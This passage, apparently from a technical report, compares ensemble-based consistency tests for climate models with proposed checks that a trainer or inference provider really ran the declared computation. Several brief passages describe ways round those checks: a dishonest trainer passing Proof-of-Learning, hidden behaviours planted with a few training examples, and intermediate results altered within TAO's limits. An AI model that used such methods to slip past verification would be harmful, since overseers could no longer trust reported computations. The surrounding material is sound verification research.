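In run A, heat has moved from cell 2 to cell 3. Both cells are far outside their normal range, but the errors cancel and the average is exactly right. In run B, only cell 4 is wrong. Accepted runs differ there by a few hundredths of a degree, so an error of 0.2 °C is easy to see. In the average, the error shrinks to 0.05 °C and has to stand out against the much larger variation in the other cells. (The standard deviation of the average assumes that the cells vary independently.)

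Averaging can also reveal a fault too small to notice in any single cell. If a fault warmed each of 10,000 independent cells by a tenth of a standard deviation, the average would shift by ten of its own standard deviations, because it varies 100 times less than a single cell. The gain is smaller in a real model, where neighbouring cells vary together, but it helps explain why global averages exposed the off-by-one error in MPAS-A so reliably. Global averages work best when a fault pushes most cells in the same direction.

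### Scoring each point of the ocean

CESM's ocean model is the Parallel Ocean Program (POP). In *Evaluating statistical consistency in the ocean model component of the Community Earth System Model*, Baker, Hu and colleagues (2016) argued that the atmosphere test would not suit POP, although they did not report trying it. POP has only five independent variables to test: temperature, salinity, sea surface height and the two horizontal components of the current. Principal components help condense 120 overlapping variables, but there is little to condense in five. The ocean's equivalents of weather systems are 10 to 100 times smaller than the atmosphere's, and the deep ocean responds to changes far more slowly. The spread among accepted runs also varies by orders of magnitude from place to place, as in the four-cell example. After a year, it was largest in the tropics and downstream of the major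 currents.

The existing check on a port of the ocean model POP compared only sea surface height in a five-day run, using the RMS difference. RMS differences had already proved inadequate when developers wanted to replace the model's solver, which repeats a calculation until the remaining error falls below a set tolerance, normally 10⁻¹³. Over three simulated years, RMS differences in temperature gave little sign that loosening the tolerance did any harm.

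RMSZ, the grid-point score from the early work on CESM's atmosphere, showed the effect more clearly. But it squares every point's score before averaging, so a few points with very small standard deviations can dominate it. Among 10,000 otherwise normal points, one point 300 standard deviations from the mean would raise RMSZ from 1 to about 3.2.

Baker and colleagues instead count outlying points, giving each the same weight however far out it is. Their 40 reference runs differed by about 10⁻¹⁴ in the starting ocean temperatures. The runs simulated the ocean and sea ice but repeated the same year of atmospheric data, which kept El Niño out. For every variable, month and grid point, the test stores the ensemble's mean and standard deviation. A developer then makes one new run and scores every point as in the four-cell example.

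A point passes if its score is between −3 and 3, and a variable passes if at least 90 per cent of its points do. The new configuration passes if all five variables pass in month 12. The share of outlying points changed little after the first year, although the team had expected to need longer runs because the ocean changes slowly.

| Change | Points within three standard deviations | Result |
|---|---|---|
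| 48, 192 or 384 processor cores instead of 96 | More than 98.8% (temperature) | Pass |
| Eight changes of compiler, optimization level or machine | At least 98.8% for every variable | Pass |
| Version 13.9 of the PGI compiler | 0.2% to 8.8%, depending on the variable | Fail |
| Solver tolerance loosened to 10⁻¹⁰ | About 90% | Borderline |
| Solver tolerance loosened to 5 × 10⁻⁹ | Well below 90% | Fail |
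| Mixing of unstable water layers doubled | About 90% | Borderline |
| The same mixing increased five or ten times | Below 90% | Fail |
| Different method for moving heat and salt | Almost none | Fail |

The compiler failure is a real example of how an average can hide differences at individual grid points. In month 12, the average east–west surface current was −0.9 cm/s with the PGI compiler and −0.8 cm/s with the usual one, yet only about 7 per cent of the grid points for that variable passed. Nobody found the cause, but version 14.7 of the PGI compiler passed.

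The limit of 10 per cent is lenient. With a 40-run ensemble, if values are normally distributed, about 0.5 per cent of points should fall outside three standard deviations by chance. For the harmless changes, between 0.3 and 1.2 per cent did. Some leniency is necessary because when a current runs slightly off its usual course in a correct run, many neighbouring points go out of range together. But Baker and colleagues chose the limits from the same experiments they used to judge the test, and they didn't work out how much leniency correlated points need.

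A fault of any size can also pass if it affects fewer than a tenth of the grid points for each variable. The differences around Antarctica in EC-Earth 3.1 might have been too local to fail this test. Baker and colleagues proposed examining named oceans separately, though mainly to locate the source of a failure. They also left out enclosed seas such as the Mediterranean, where the model artificially corrects the salinity.

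By March 2024, developers were using the ocean test alongside the tests for CESM's atmosphere and land models, according to slides by Baker and colleagues. Developers can't use the ocean test on runs with an active atmosphere, because El Niño and other slow variations would make correct runs fail.

### A more sensitive ocean test

A stricter decision rule can detect far smaller changes. *Ensuring Statistical Reproducibility of Ocean Model Simulations in the Age of Hybrid Computing* (Mahajan, 2021) compared two full ensembles of E3SM's ocean model, using a K–S test at every grid point and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests. The new configuration fails if even one point shows a significant difference.

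He varied a coefficient that controls the transport of heat and salt by eddies too small for the grid. With 30 runs in each ensemble, the test always detected a reduction of about 0.06 per cent, from 1,800 to 1,799 m²/s. It detected a reduction to 1,799.95 m²/s about 40 per cent of the time.

The small spread among the model's runs probably explains much of this. The runs used cells about 240 km across and repeated the same year of atmospheric data, so accepted runs stayed close together and a tiny shift stood out. Mahajan acknowledges that a change of 1 m²/s may not matter scientifically and that the test may be too strict. He planned to ask ocean scientists how large a difference the test should accept.

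### Cell-by-cell tests of a weather model

After two major software updates to the Swiss supercomputer Piz Daint, in September 2020 and March 2021, the regional weather and climate model COSMO no longer gave bit-for-bit identical results. Researchers had previously made COSMO's results match exactly on ordinary processors (CPUs) and GPUs by adding parentheses to every formula and restricting the compiler, but this slowed the CPU version by 37 per cent and the GPU version by 13 per cent. Zeman and Schär (2022) instead developed a statistical test, described in *An ensemble-based statistical methodology to detect differences in weather and climate model executables*.

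Their runs covered Europe and part of northern Africa with cells 50 km across. After leaving out the edges of the region, where outside data drive the model, they had 102 × 99 cells to compare. They tested 16 variables, such as rainfall and surface pressure, every few hours without averaging over space. The method needs a reference ensemble and a control ensemble from the old configuration, and a third ensemble from the new one. For each variable and time:

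1. Draw a random group of runs from each ensemble, for example 50 out of 100.
2. In every cell, compare the control group with the reference group using a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the values together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Record the share of cells that differ significantly at the 5 per cent level.
3. Do the same for the new group and the reference group.
4. Repeat this 100 times. The new configuration fails if its average share is at least as high as the 95th percentile of the control's shares.

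Suppose 95 of the 100 control comparisons show differences in fewer than 9 per cent of cells. A new configuration that shows differences in 12 per cent of cells on average would fail, and one that averages 7 per cent would pass.

The control is necessary because neighbouring cells are correlated. With 10,000 independent cells, about 500 would differ by chance, and 537 or more would do so less than 5 per cent of the time. With 100 independent cells, the corresponding limit is ten, or 10 per cent of the cells. So if 10,000 correlated cells carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the limit should be about 1,000 rather than 537. The right limit depends on the variable and the weather and changes during the run, but the control measures it directly.

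Comparing the result with the control also avoids mistaking a real change for a pass in variables such as rainfall. Where every run is dry, the two groups can't differ, so even a real change might affect fewer than 5 per cent of all cells.

However, the procedure compares an average with the 95th percentile of individual results, so its false positive rate isn't 5 per cent. Zeman and Schär found almost no false positives in most of their trials, but more when they drew groups of 150 from ensembles of 200. Any two such groups share at least 100 runs, so the control's results vary too little and the limit falls too low. For that combination of sizes, they suggest accepting a configuration if no more than 10 per cent of its separate tests fail.

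### What the COSMO test detected

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra smoothing at 0.5% of the model's default strength | Detected in all 16 variables |
| Extra smoothing at 0.1% of the default strength | Detected in many variables, but less often |
| Minimum vertical mixing of heat lowered from 0.35 to 0.30 | Detected in air temperature, mostly in the first 25 days |
| Drag from small-scale mountains turned off | Detected almost throughout a 90-day run |
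| Single precision instead of double | Detected in almost every variable |
| CPU instead of GPU | Not detected |
| Update of Piz Daint's software | Not detected |

The smoothing removes small-scale differences between neighbouring cells. At full strength, it reduces the shortest waves the grid can represent by about a third in each time step. Zeman and Schär normally ran the model without smoothing, and could detect it at a thousandth of full strength. At 0.5 per cent of full strength, its effect on the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of weather patterns in the middle of the atmosphere, was detectable for about 60 hours before internal variability hid it.

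They then averaged the output over square tiles of up to 16 × 16 cells before testing it. Larger tiles made the test less sensitive to both levels of smoothing, whatever the ensemble size. This is direct evidence that averaging can hide a change, but testing individual cells is especially well suited to detecting smoothing, which mainly evens out differences between neighbours. Averaging doesn't always hide such changes, since CESM's nine-step test uses global averages and still detected a 10 per cent change in horizontal diffusion every time.

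Deep soil moisture changes more slowly than air temperature. The lower limit on heat mixing affected it less, but the effect remained detectable for longer. At a depth of 2.86 metres, the runs hardly differed for the first few days because the disturbance had not yet arrived, so early results there were of little use.

For the single-precision experiment, Zeman and Schär multiplied the starting values by random factors within 10⁻⁴ of 1. These changes were large enough to survive rounding, so the runs were not identical, as the MPAS-A runs had been. The test detected about as many differences as it had with the smoothing at 0.5 per cent, even though the soil model and parts of the radiation code stayed in double precision. Some differences appeared after one time step, before rounding errors could grow. Zeman and Schär suspected that these came from the formulas used to calculate output quantities,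 such as the height of a pressure surface, which requires a sum over many layers.

Switzerland's weather service, MeteoSwiss, uses the single-precision version for its forecasts, after finding only very small differences in performance from the double-precision version. In one case, single precision reduced the computing resources needed by a factor of about 1.4. The weather service's conclusion is compatible with the statistical test's result, because a detectable difference can be too small to affect the usefulness of a forecast.

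The GPU version passed on all 16 variables with 100 runs per ensemble, although developers had rewritten the model's code for GPUs and its results did not match the CPU version's bit for bit. To test the Piz Daint update, the supercomputing centre recreated the old software environment in a container, which packages a program with the software it depends on. The container reproduced earlier results exactly, so Zeman and Schär could use it as a reference in place of the original environment, which was no longer available. They found no difference between the old and new environments, but they used only 50 runs per ensemble and could have missed a small one.

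### Finding the source of a difference

A map of the cells that differ can help developers find a fault, but it doesn't identify the code responsible. The team rewriting part of ICON, another weather and climate model, has used several levels of testing. *Global storm resolving simulations in a python framework* (Dipankar, 2023) lists Zeman and Schär's test alongside one that uses global averages.

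*Toward exascale climate modelling* (Dipankar, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) describes a more local check from the same project. The code that calculates air motion consists of about 60 small computations. During development, the program could run the old and new versions of each computation and report an error if the results differed by more than a set tolerance. This catches a mistake before chaos can amplify it and identifies the computation that contains it. The check requires both versions of the code, which a verifier may not have.

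### Training a classifier on the full output

Dalmasso and colleagues object that CESM's principal component test has no theoretical guarantees about its error rates. They propose HECT, a classifier-based test that could use patterns that neither averages nor separate tests of each cell would show. The classifier could be a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used to recognize images, which could take whole maps of model output as input. Other classifiers could use the sequence of time steps instead of only the last one.

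The threshold for too large a difference would come from repeatedly training the classifier on ensembles from the accepted configuration and recording the test statistic each time. This would show how large the statistic gets by chance. It also accounts for relationships between grid points, because the accepted runs contain the same relationships.

Developers would find where the two groups differ by looking for estimated probabilities that differ significantly from the overall share of new runs. As evidence that this works, Dalmasso and colleagues cite earlier research that used the method to compare images of galaxies. But a classifier that reads an entire climate map gives only one probability per run, so developers would need another step to find which region influenced that probability.

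Climate Change AI, which hosts the paper by Dalmasso and colleagues, lists it as a proposal. In their first planned experiment, they would give the classifier the same global averages as the nine-step test and see whether the two methods agreed. They suggested using networks trained on other data to compensate for the small number of runs, but this could make it harder to know which differences the classifier would miss.

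### Sensitivity, cost and neighbouring points

| | Ocean test | COSMO test | HECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted runs | 40 | Two ensembles of 50 to 200 | Several ensembles, perhaps hundreds of runs each |
| New runs | 1 | 50 to 200 | A few |
| Length of runs | One year | Usually a few days | About five hours, if it uses nine-step runs |
| Smallest reported change | Borderline when mixing doubled | Smoothing at 0.1% of default strength | None reported |
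| Allowance for related points | Up to 10% of points may be outliers | Comparison with a control ensemble | Comparison with repeated accepted ensembles |

The sensitivity figures come from different models and different changes, so the tests can't be ranked directly from them. But the COSMO test has a clear advantage in detecting small changes because it uses many new runs and sets its limit by measuring how much accepted runs differ, whereas the ocean test allows the same wide margin everywhere.

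The COSMO test takes little compute because its runs are short and coarse. A ten-day run took about four minutes on one node, so an ensemble of 50 took three to four node-hours. Developing the method took more compute. The dataset that Zeman and Schär published in 2021 includes 600 five-day runs of the standard GPU version alone. They also tried the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which needs no control ensemble. It detected the smoothing about as well but gave three to four times as many false positives.

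Once the reference ensemble exists, the ocean test takes much less computation for each new configuration because it needs only one new run. For the same reason, it is the closest of the three tests to the situation of a verifier who has a single result from the trainer.

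## Checks proposed for AI computations

Computer scientists have proposed several ways to compare a reported AI computation with a re-run. Some accept any difference below a tolerance, while others remove rounding differences so that the two results match exactly. Researchers have tested several of these methods only on inference, the use of a finished model to answer queries. Unlike training, inference doesn't feed each result into the next step.

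### One distance for all the weights

*Proof-of-Learning* compares the re-run weights with the reported ones and allows a distance of up to δ between them. This tolerance must be larger than the largest error measured in honest re-runs and smaller than the distance measured between two models that started from different random weights and saw the data in a different order. The table gives honest errors as a share of that upper limit, for a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps.

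| Length of re-run | Honest error |
|---|---|
| One step | 0.001 |
| Whole run | 0.955 |
| Whole run, with the software's deterministic mode on | 0.569 |

By the end of the run, an honest copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model, so the verifier has to re-run short segments. Checkpoints about 390 steps apart kept the error well below 1. Deterministic mode did not reduce the error for a second, larger network, and it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

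The upper distance suits the paper's main purpose of settling who trained a model. It is much less useful to a verifier looking for undeclared data, because a few altered batches could move the weights far less than a fresh start would. Any tolerance between the two limits will separate honest re-runs from unrelated models, but that doesn't show how well the test detects smaller changes.

If a trainer claims to have started from random weights, the verifier also applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the first checkpoint fits the declared random distribution. The small classifier's weights failed this test after an average of seven training steps, when the network was still barely better than guessing.

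Later research showed that a dishonest trainer could cheat and still pass this check (cited in Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*).

The two schemes also choose segments differently. *Proof-of-Learning* re-runs the segments with the largest changes in the weights, where it expects forgery to be easiest to see. *SciCheck* picks segments at random after the trainer has published a fingerprint of its checkpoints. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier re-runs k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

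1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Re-running 20 randomly chosen segments has an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one fabricated segment if a tenth of them are fabricated, but only an 18 per cent chance if one in a hundred is. These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a fabricated segment. They do not cover segments that the trainer computed with a small undeclared change, which might fall within the tolerance.

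*SciCheck* measures each error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. Its full procedure, which also includes a statistical check, rejected between 0 and 4.4 per cent of honest runs. The networks tested had at most 500,000 parameters. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier has to train a reference model, so the method would be impractical for a large language model.

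### Choosing a tolerance by hand

*Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (Li, 2025) illustrates the risk of choosing a tolerance without measuring honest variation. Li ran 19 image models on a CPU and compared their outputs with those from a GPU and from compiled versions of the same models. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, 120 of 168 comparisons passed. With a tolerance a thousand times looser, only four more passed.

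A slightly larger tolerance therefore wouldn't have prevented most of the failures. Li traces many of them to ties and to operations that one system didn't fully support. For example, an object detector ranks its candidate boxes before discarding overlapping ones, so a difference in the last digit can swap two boxes and change which one it keeps. In one case, sorting tied boxes by their coordinates removed the disagreement. The "if" statements in climate models turn small differences into large ones in the same way.

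### A limit for each operation

A neural network consists of a long series of operations, such as matrix multiplications. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) set a separate limit on the rounding error of each operation. They designed the method for customers who pay a provider to run a model and want to check that the provider ran the right one.

The first kind of limit comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. In single precision, each basic operation has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. When a processor adds n numbers, the error in the total can't exceed approximately

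(n − 1) × u × Σ|xᵢ|

An error that large would require nearly every rounding to go the same way. If the roundings are independent and average zero, they mostly cancel, and at least 99.93 per cent of the time the error stays below about

4 × √(n − 1) × u × Σ|xᵢ|

For 4,097 numbers, the second limit is 16 times tighter than the first. Neither limit requires any measurements. The first holds for any chip that follows the standard rules, but the second could fail on a chip whose rounding errors tend to go in one direction.

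The other kind of limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs, using four types of Nvidia GPU. For every operator and every pair of GPUs, they compared the outputs number by number and recorded the size of the differences at percentiles from the 1st to the 100th. At each percentile, the limit is the largest value from any input and any pair of GPUs, multiplied by three as a safety margin.

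An invented example shows why they use the whole range of percentiles.

| Percentile | Largest honest difference | Limit | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 99th | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100th | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Result A passes. Every number in result B is off by the same small amount. Result B's largest difference is smaller than result A's, but it fails at the 50th percentile because rounding in an honest computation changes most numbers by much less than that amount.

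For the two language models they tested, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operator

Rounding limits for a whole network would be too loose to be useful, so TAO searches for the operator where a disagreement begins. Suppose a model has 2,048 operators, and a verifier's final output differs from the provider's by more than the measured limits. The provider divides the operators into two consecutive halves and publishes fingerprints of the numbers that pass between them. The verifier re-runs the first half. If the two parties' outputs for that half differ by more than the limits, the search continues in that half. Otherwise both parties accept the output, and the search moves to the second half. After 11 rounds, one operator remains, and the parties agree on its inputs.

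The verifier then compares the provider's output for that operator with the theoretical limits. If the output exceeds them, the provider loses the dispute. If it doesn't, a committee re-runs the operator and votes on whether the output is within the tighter, measured limits. Climate modellers similarly compare old and new code one routine at a time, before chaos can amplify a difference.

In tests on four models, the search took 11 to 13 rounds when each round split the operators in half. Splitting one of the models into 12 or more parts reduced this to about three rounds. The verifier did between 0.4 and 1.2 times the computation needed to run the model once.

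Yao and colleagues found no false alarms when they checked 1,000 honest inputs, even without the safety margin, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. They also tried to change a model's answer by altering intermediate results within the limits. No attempt succeeded against the measured limits, but up to 2.4 per cent succeeded against the tighter theoretical limits on Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Ordinary use of the method adds little overhead for the provider, as the deterministic settings it requires slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3 per cent.

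These experiments covered only inference in single precision. Large models often use a 16-bit format called bf16, whose rounding unit is about 65,000 times larger. A new type of GPU or a software update can also push honest results outside the measured limits, so someone has to repeat the measurements.

Yao and colleagues suggest checking training by finding the first disputed step and then the disputed operator within it, but they did not test this. They found that rounding differences did not grow steadily from a network's first layer to its last. In training, however, differences from each step carry over to the next.

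*TTrace* (2025) offers some evidence that comparing intermediate results works for training. It describes a tool for debugging training spread over many chips. The tool compares intermediate values with those from a trusted single-device version and bases the allowed differences on an analysis of rounding error. It found 14 bugs in Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, three of them previously unknown. Its users are developers looking for their own mistakes, so they can inspect every intermediate value.

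### Checking a language model's answers

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check inference from a language model's answers alone. The model builds an answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. The software then adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

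zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they can choose different tokens only if their values of ℓᵢ differ. The verifier calculates its own totals and subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest one. Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.31 for "cat", 5.30 for "dog" and 2.00 for "stone". The difference is zero if the provider chose "cat", 0.01 if it chose "dog" and 3.31 if it chose "stone". Rounding could easily explain a difference of 0.01, but 3.31 would be hard to explain that way.

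The verifier feeds the provider's answer through the model and scores each token given the tokens before it. This resets the comparison at every position, so differences can't grow along the answer as they do in a climate run. If the verifier generated its own answer instead, that answer could diverge from the provider's after the first mismatch. In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly.

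One token carries little information, so the method averages the differences over many tokens. To set the threshold, the team generated about a million tokens from each of several honest configurations, which ran on either one or four Nvidia GPUs (A100 or H200). They evaluated the method at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

For Llama 3.1 8B, 300 tokens were enough to detect a provider that had compressed the model's weights to four bits each. It took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, which was storing the model's cache (its working memory of the conversation) at eight bits per value.

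The larger model Qwen3-30B-A3B gave more variable results on different hardware. When the threshold had to allow for both types of GPU, the basic method could no longer reliably detect two small faults: a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a bug that occasionally chose at random between the two most likely tokens. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect both. A climate test would lose statistical power in the same way if its ensemble combined runs with and without fused multiply-add.

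Karvonen and colleagues also had to decide what counted as an honest computation. They had planned to include a second inference program, from the company Hugging Face, but left it out of the main comparison because its results on Qwen3-30B-A3B differed from the reference program's by about as much as those produced with the eight-bit cache. They say that users have to decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

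A simpler proposal for setting the threshold is to choose a small change the user will tolerate, such as using an eight-bit cache, measure its effect, and flag anything larger. Wan and colleagues did something similar for climate models, judging new code against the error from a two-second time step.

In a second version of the method, the provider also saves a compressed record of the network's internal values. The verifier can use this record to detect four-bit weights from two tokens. To detect the eight-bit cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B almost perfectly, the provider had to save about 0.3 bytes per token when both parties used H200s, and 7.25 bytes per token when the provider used A100s and the verifier used H200s.

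Both versions cover only inference. Neither can show how a trainer produced the weights.

### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh make training exactly repeatable on a different type of GPU, so the final weights need no tolerance. The trainer calculates in double precision and rounds to single precision after each layer. The two GPUs' double-precision results differ only in the last digits, so rounding usually removes the difference.

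Rounding fails to make the two values match when they lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if both parties round to two decimal places, the trainer's 1.23501 becomes 1.24 and the verifier's 1.23499 becomes 1.23. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded up, and the verifier rounds up too.

The verifier must not copy every rounding decision, though. If the trainer gets 1.23999 and the verifier gets 1.24001, both should round to 1.24, but the trainer rounds up to do so. If the verifier also rounded up, it would get 1.25. The trainer therefore tells the verifier to ignore the record whenever a value is already very close to its rounded version. The threshold for "very close" depends on how much the GPUs' results differ, so the team measured this for each type of layer by running random inputs on pairs of GPUs. Exact replay still relies on a calibrated threshold,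 but an error in it would show up as a mismatch between honest runs.

The team tested the method by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. In both tests, the verifier's weights matched the trainer's bit for bit across every pairing of three types of Nvidia GPU.

| Cost per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
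|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Verifier's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Record of rounding decisions | 96 MB | 20 MB |

The baseline is the same step without rounding or logging, so it may already include the time spent on double-precision arithmetic, which is slow on many AI chips. At 96 MB per step, the full ResNet-50 run of about 78,000 steps would produce roughly 7.5 terabytes of records, for a model thousands of times smaller than today's largest. The verifier needed only about 25 of the roughly 450 million decisions recorded at each step, but nobody could predict which ones.

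When training can be reproduced exactly, disputes are easy to settle. Both parties keep short fingerprints of their checkpoints and search for the first checkpoint where the fingerprints differ, halving the range each time. A judge then needs to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

Srivastava and colleagues also found that models trained on different GPUs ended up 1.1 units apart in their weights, compared with 133 units for models that saw the data in a different order. Even a loose tolerance would therefore catch a trainer that had reordered all its data. They did not measure the effect of changing only a few batches, which would be much smaller.

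### Training that matches on any machine

Checking the language model that Donaghy and colleagues trained in 2026 requires no record of rounding decisions, because every chip does the additions in the same order. Ordinary training software distributes batches differently when the number of GPUs changes, so the researchers defined the training data as a single sequence that doesn't depend on the hardware. One computer can therefore reconstruct the batch that a whole cluster used. No single volunteer could repeat the entire run, so the researchers propose that many people each check a few steps.

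They argue that exact matching is worth its fivefold cost. A trainer can plant a hidden behaviour in a model with only a few training examples, and a check that allows small differences might miss it. An exact check would catch any undeclared example that changed even one digit of the weights, provided somebody re-ran the training step that used it.

Other researchers are extending exact matching to the hardware and number formats that large models use. *CertiSum* (2026) reports bit-for-bit identical training in MXFP4, a four-bit format, across platforms and ways of dividing the work among chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) covers only inference, but reports identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU for a network's linear layers, which do most of its matrix multiplication. The tests in *EigenAI* had found no matches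 between two GPU generations.

### How the tolerances compare with a reference ensemble

| Method | Tested on | What sets the tolerance | Hardware sampled | Relations between quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CESM's nine-step test | Climate runs | 350 runs with perturbed starting states | One machine | Yes, through principal components |
| *Proof-of-Learning* | Training | Honest re-runs and separately trained models | Depends on the verifier | No, one distance |
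| *SciCheck*, re-run segments | Training of small networks | The verifier's own segments | The verifier's own | No, one distance |
| Yao and colleagues | Inference | 50 inputs per model, with a threefold margin | Four types of GPU | No, each operator separately |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Inference | About a million tokens per configuration | Two types of GPU | No, one average |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Training | Random inputs to each type of layer | Pairs of GPU types | Not needed for an exact match |

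A climate ensemble repeats one simulation many times, whereas the AI methods mostly sample different inputs or segments and repeat each only a few times. Yao and colleagues set their limits at three times the largest difference in their sample, so they have no calculated false positive rate. Their only evidence about that rate is that no failures occurred in 1,000 trials. Karvonen and colleagues come closer to climate practice because they choose a false positive rate and set the threshold from the distribution of honest scores.

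A tolerance estimated from a sample of different segments can also be misleading for any one of them. *Proof-of-Learning* found that the honest error rose sharply when the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was very high. If a run's learning rate varies a lot, a single δ could be too strict for some segments and too lenient for others. *SciCheck* partly corrects for this by dividing the error by the distance the weights moved. Re-running the disputed segment several times would measure its variation directly.

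The AI methods sample hardware differences better than CESM's single-machine ensembles did. Yao and colleagues set their limits by comparing different GPUs, so the limits allow for differences between those chips.

Most of these checks ignore how quantities vary together, which is their main weakness. A distance between two sets of weights combines millions of differences into one number, like the RMS difference that failed to expose the off-by-one error in MPAS-A. Nobody has shown whether the weights or gradients of a neural network have relationships that are as stable as those between climate variables and that a test could use.

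The statistical check in *SciCheck* is a partial exception. At each training step, it records 13 statistics, such as the loss and the size of the gradient, plus one for each layer it tracks. A neural network learns how these normally change together over successive steps from a single reference run that the verifier performs. The check detected tampering that affected every step strongly enough, but most of the accuracy came from re-running segments of training, because no statistical method the team tried could distinguish a fabricated record from an honest one.

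## Applying an ensemble test to a segment of AI training

Whether an ensemble test could work on a training segment depends on how much the results of honest re-runs vary. Several teams have measured how strongly training amplifies small differences, though none did so to check a trainer's report.

### How training amplifies a tiny change

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier 100 times with different random starting weights. On average, two of the finished models disagreed on 10.7 per cent of the test images. When they instead gave every run the same starting weights and changed one randomly chosen weight in each run by the smallest amount single precision allows, two models still disagreed on an average of 10.6 per cent of the images. Linear models showed almost none of this instability, but adding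 a single hidden layer brought it back.

The effect of a change also depends on when it is made. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier to a chosen point, copied it, slightly altered the copy's weights and trained both versions on the same data with all other randomness removed. They then moved gradually from one set of final weights to the other and measured how far the loss (the model's error) rose along the way. A large rise means that the two runs reached different solutions. Altering one weight at the very start of training was enough to cause a large rise. The same small changes had a much weaker effect when made 0.5 per cent of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights had any effect.

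Summers and Dinneen had found no such early window. Their models varied nearly as much when the randomness began after 50 of the 500 passes through the data as when it began at the start. But they let the randomness continue to the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made only one change. A verifier's re-run on a different chip rounds differently at every step, so in this respect it is closer to Summers and Dinneen's 2021 experiment.

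Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between two runs did not grow exponentially, and that changes of very different sizes produced nearly the same growth curve. The exponential formula for chaotic systems therefore predicts this growth poorly. A verifier would have to measure the spread at each segment length instead of calculating it from the size of the rounding error.

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) report the experiment most relevant to a verifier, because it restarts a language model from saved checkpoints. They trained a 77-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps. From each of ten checkpoints, they continued training twice on the same batches, once unchanged and once after a relative change of about 10⁻⁵ to the weights or to the optimizer's stored averages. The table compares the most and least sensitive checkpoints.

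| After changing the weights by 10⁻⁵ | From step 2,000 | From step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative distance between updates after 200 steps | 0.960 | 0.039 |
| Relative distance between weights after 1,000 steps | about 0.4 | below 0.015 |
| Positions where the most likely next token differs, after 1,000 steps | about 27% | 1–1.5% |
| Generated texts that stay identical, after 1,000 steps | 0% | 75% |

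Two unrelated updates of equal length would be about 1.41 apart, so the runs from step 2,000 had diverged substantially. Yet the loss on held-out text differed by at most 0.06, compared with a fall from 5.48 to 3.92 during training. The distance between updates closely followed the learning rate, with a correlation of 0.98 across the ten checkpoints. In a larger model of 1.5 billion parameters, trained further from its published weights, such changes altered the most likely token in only about 2.3 per cent of cases.

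These experiments used artificial changes, whereas *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* measured the effect of ordinary GPU rounding in three runs of a one-billion-parameter model with the same starting weights, data, code and settings. After one step, at least 93 of the model's 99 weight arrays differed, and the relative distance between runs was 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. After 100 steps the distance was 1.9 × 10⁻², about 7,600 times larger. A separate experiment repeated a full run on different hardware and software. After 2,500 steps, the repeat was 86 per cent as far from the original as a run with a different random seed was, and at the end it was 94 per cent as far. These runs began from random weights, when training is probably most sensitive, so runs of a later segment may diverge less.

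### The closest existing tests

No published study appears to have applied CESM's consistency test, or any of the other climate tests, to AI training. The nearest equivalent is the debugging tool in *TTrace*. To set its thresholds, the tool runs the trusted single-device version twice, changing the inputs the second time by about one rounding error, and records how much the intermediate values change. This design, with its single perturbed run, is nearly the one Rosinski and Williamson used in 1997. The tool covers a single training step. In its main example, a bug produced errors about 100 times the rounding unit, while errors in correct runs stayed close to that unit.

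*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) uses a method based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare models from different training runs and to suggest how many runs to sample. The runs differ in random seed, so the method measures how much a training procedure's results vary across seeds. A verifier who knows the seed needs to measure the much smaller variation that remains when the seed is fixed.

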